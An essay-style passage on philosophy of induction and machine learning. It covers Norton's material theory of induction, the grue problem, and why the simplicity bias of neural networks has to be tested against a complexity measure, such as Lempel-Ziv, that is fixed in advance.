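The philosopher John Norton rejects general rules of induction, including a general preference for simplicity. According to his material theory of induction, facts about the particular subject justify an inductive inference. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can infer that all samples do, because samples of a chemical element generally share their melting point. If a few samples of wax melt at 91 °C, we can't infer that all wax does, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Both inferences have the same form and are equally simple. On Norton's view, when an appeal to simplicity works, it stands in for background facts of this kind.

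Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree with Norton about classical learning theory. Its advice to use a class with low capacity, or to give up some fit for a simpler class, follows from theorems that don't assume the world is simple. They are much closer to him on the newer explanations, since they think a preference for simple functions needs support from facts about the task. Batterman and Woodward's work on correlations in photographs provides such facts for one domain.

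Norton's theory deals with grue more easily than a general rule can. We expect emeralds to stay green because we know something about what gives them their colour, and that knowledge does not involve the year 2030. But the knowledge came from earlier inductions, which needed facts of their own, so the theory has a regress too. The theory also makes it harder to explain why one type of network does well on photographs, tables and text, since the relevant local facts for each seem to have little in common.

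### Fixing the measure in advance

Furman's two-part claim can hold even though simplicity depends on the language of description, provided that whoever tests it uses one fixed measure of simplicity for both the learner and the task, and doesn't derive that measure from the learner's behaviour. If a function counted as simple because random weights produce it often, and so had a short codeword, it would be trivially true that networks favour simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv compression, which is defined independently of neural networks, so they could have found that the frequent functions were complex.

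We then have to apply the same measure to tasks, as Mingard and colleagues did when they varied the bias and the target separately. They found that a stronger bias helped on simple targets and lost its advantage on complex ones, a result that the definition of Lempel-Ziv complexity didn't guarantee. Such a test can be informative even if the measure isn't the only correct measure of simplicity. The choice of measure matters less if other reasonable measures give similar results, as they did for the frequencies of functions in the small network.

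Someone who chooses a measure of simplicity only after seeing a result can count almost any result as support for the claim. For example, ReLU networks are slow to learn addition modulo 27, which counts against the claim if simplicity means program length, but supports it if simplicity means that the output rises and falls very little.
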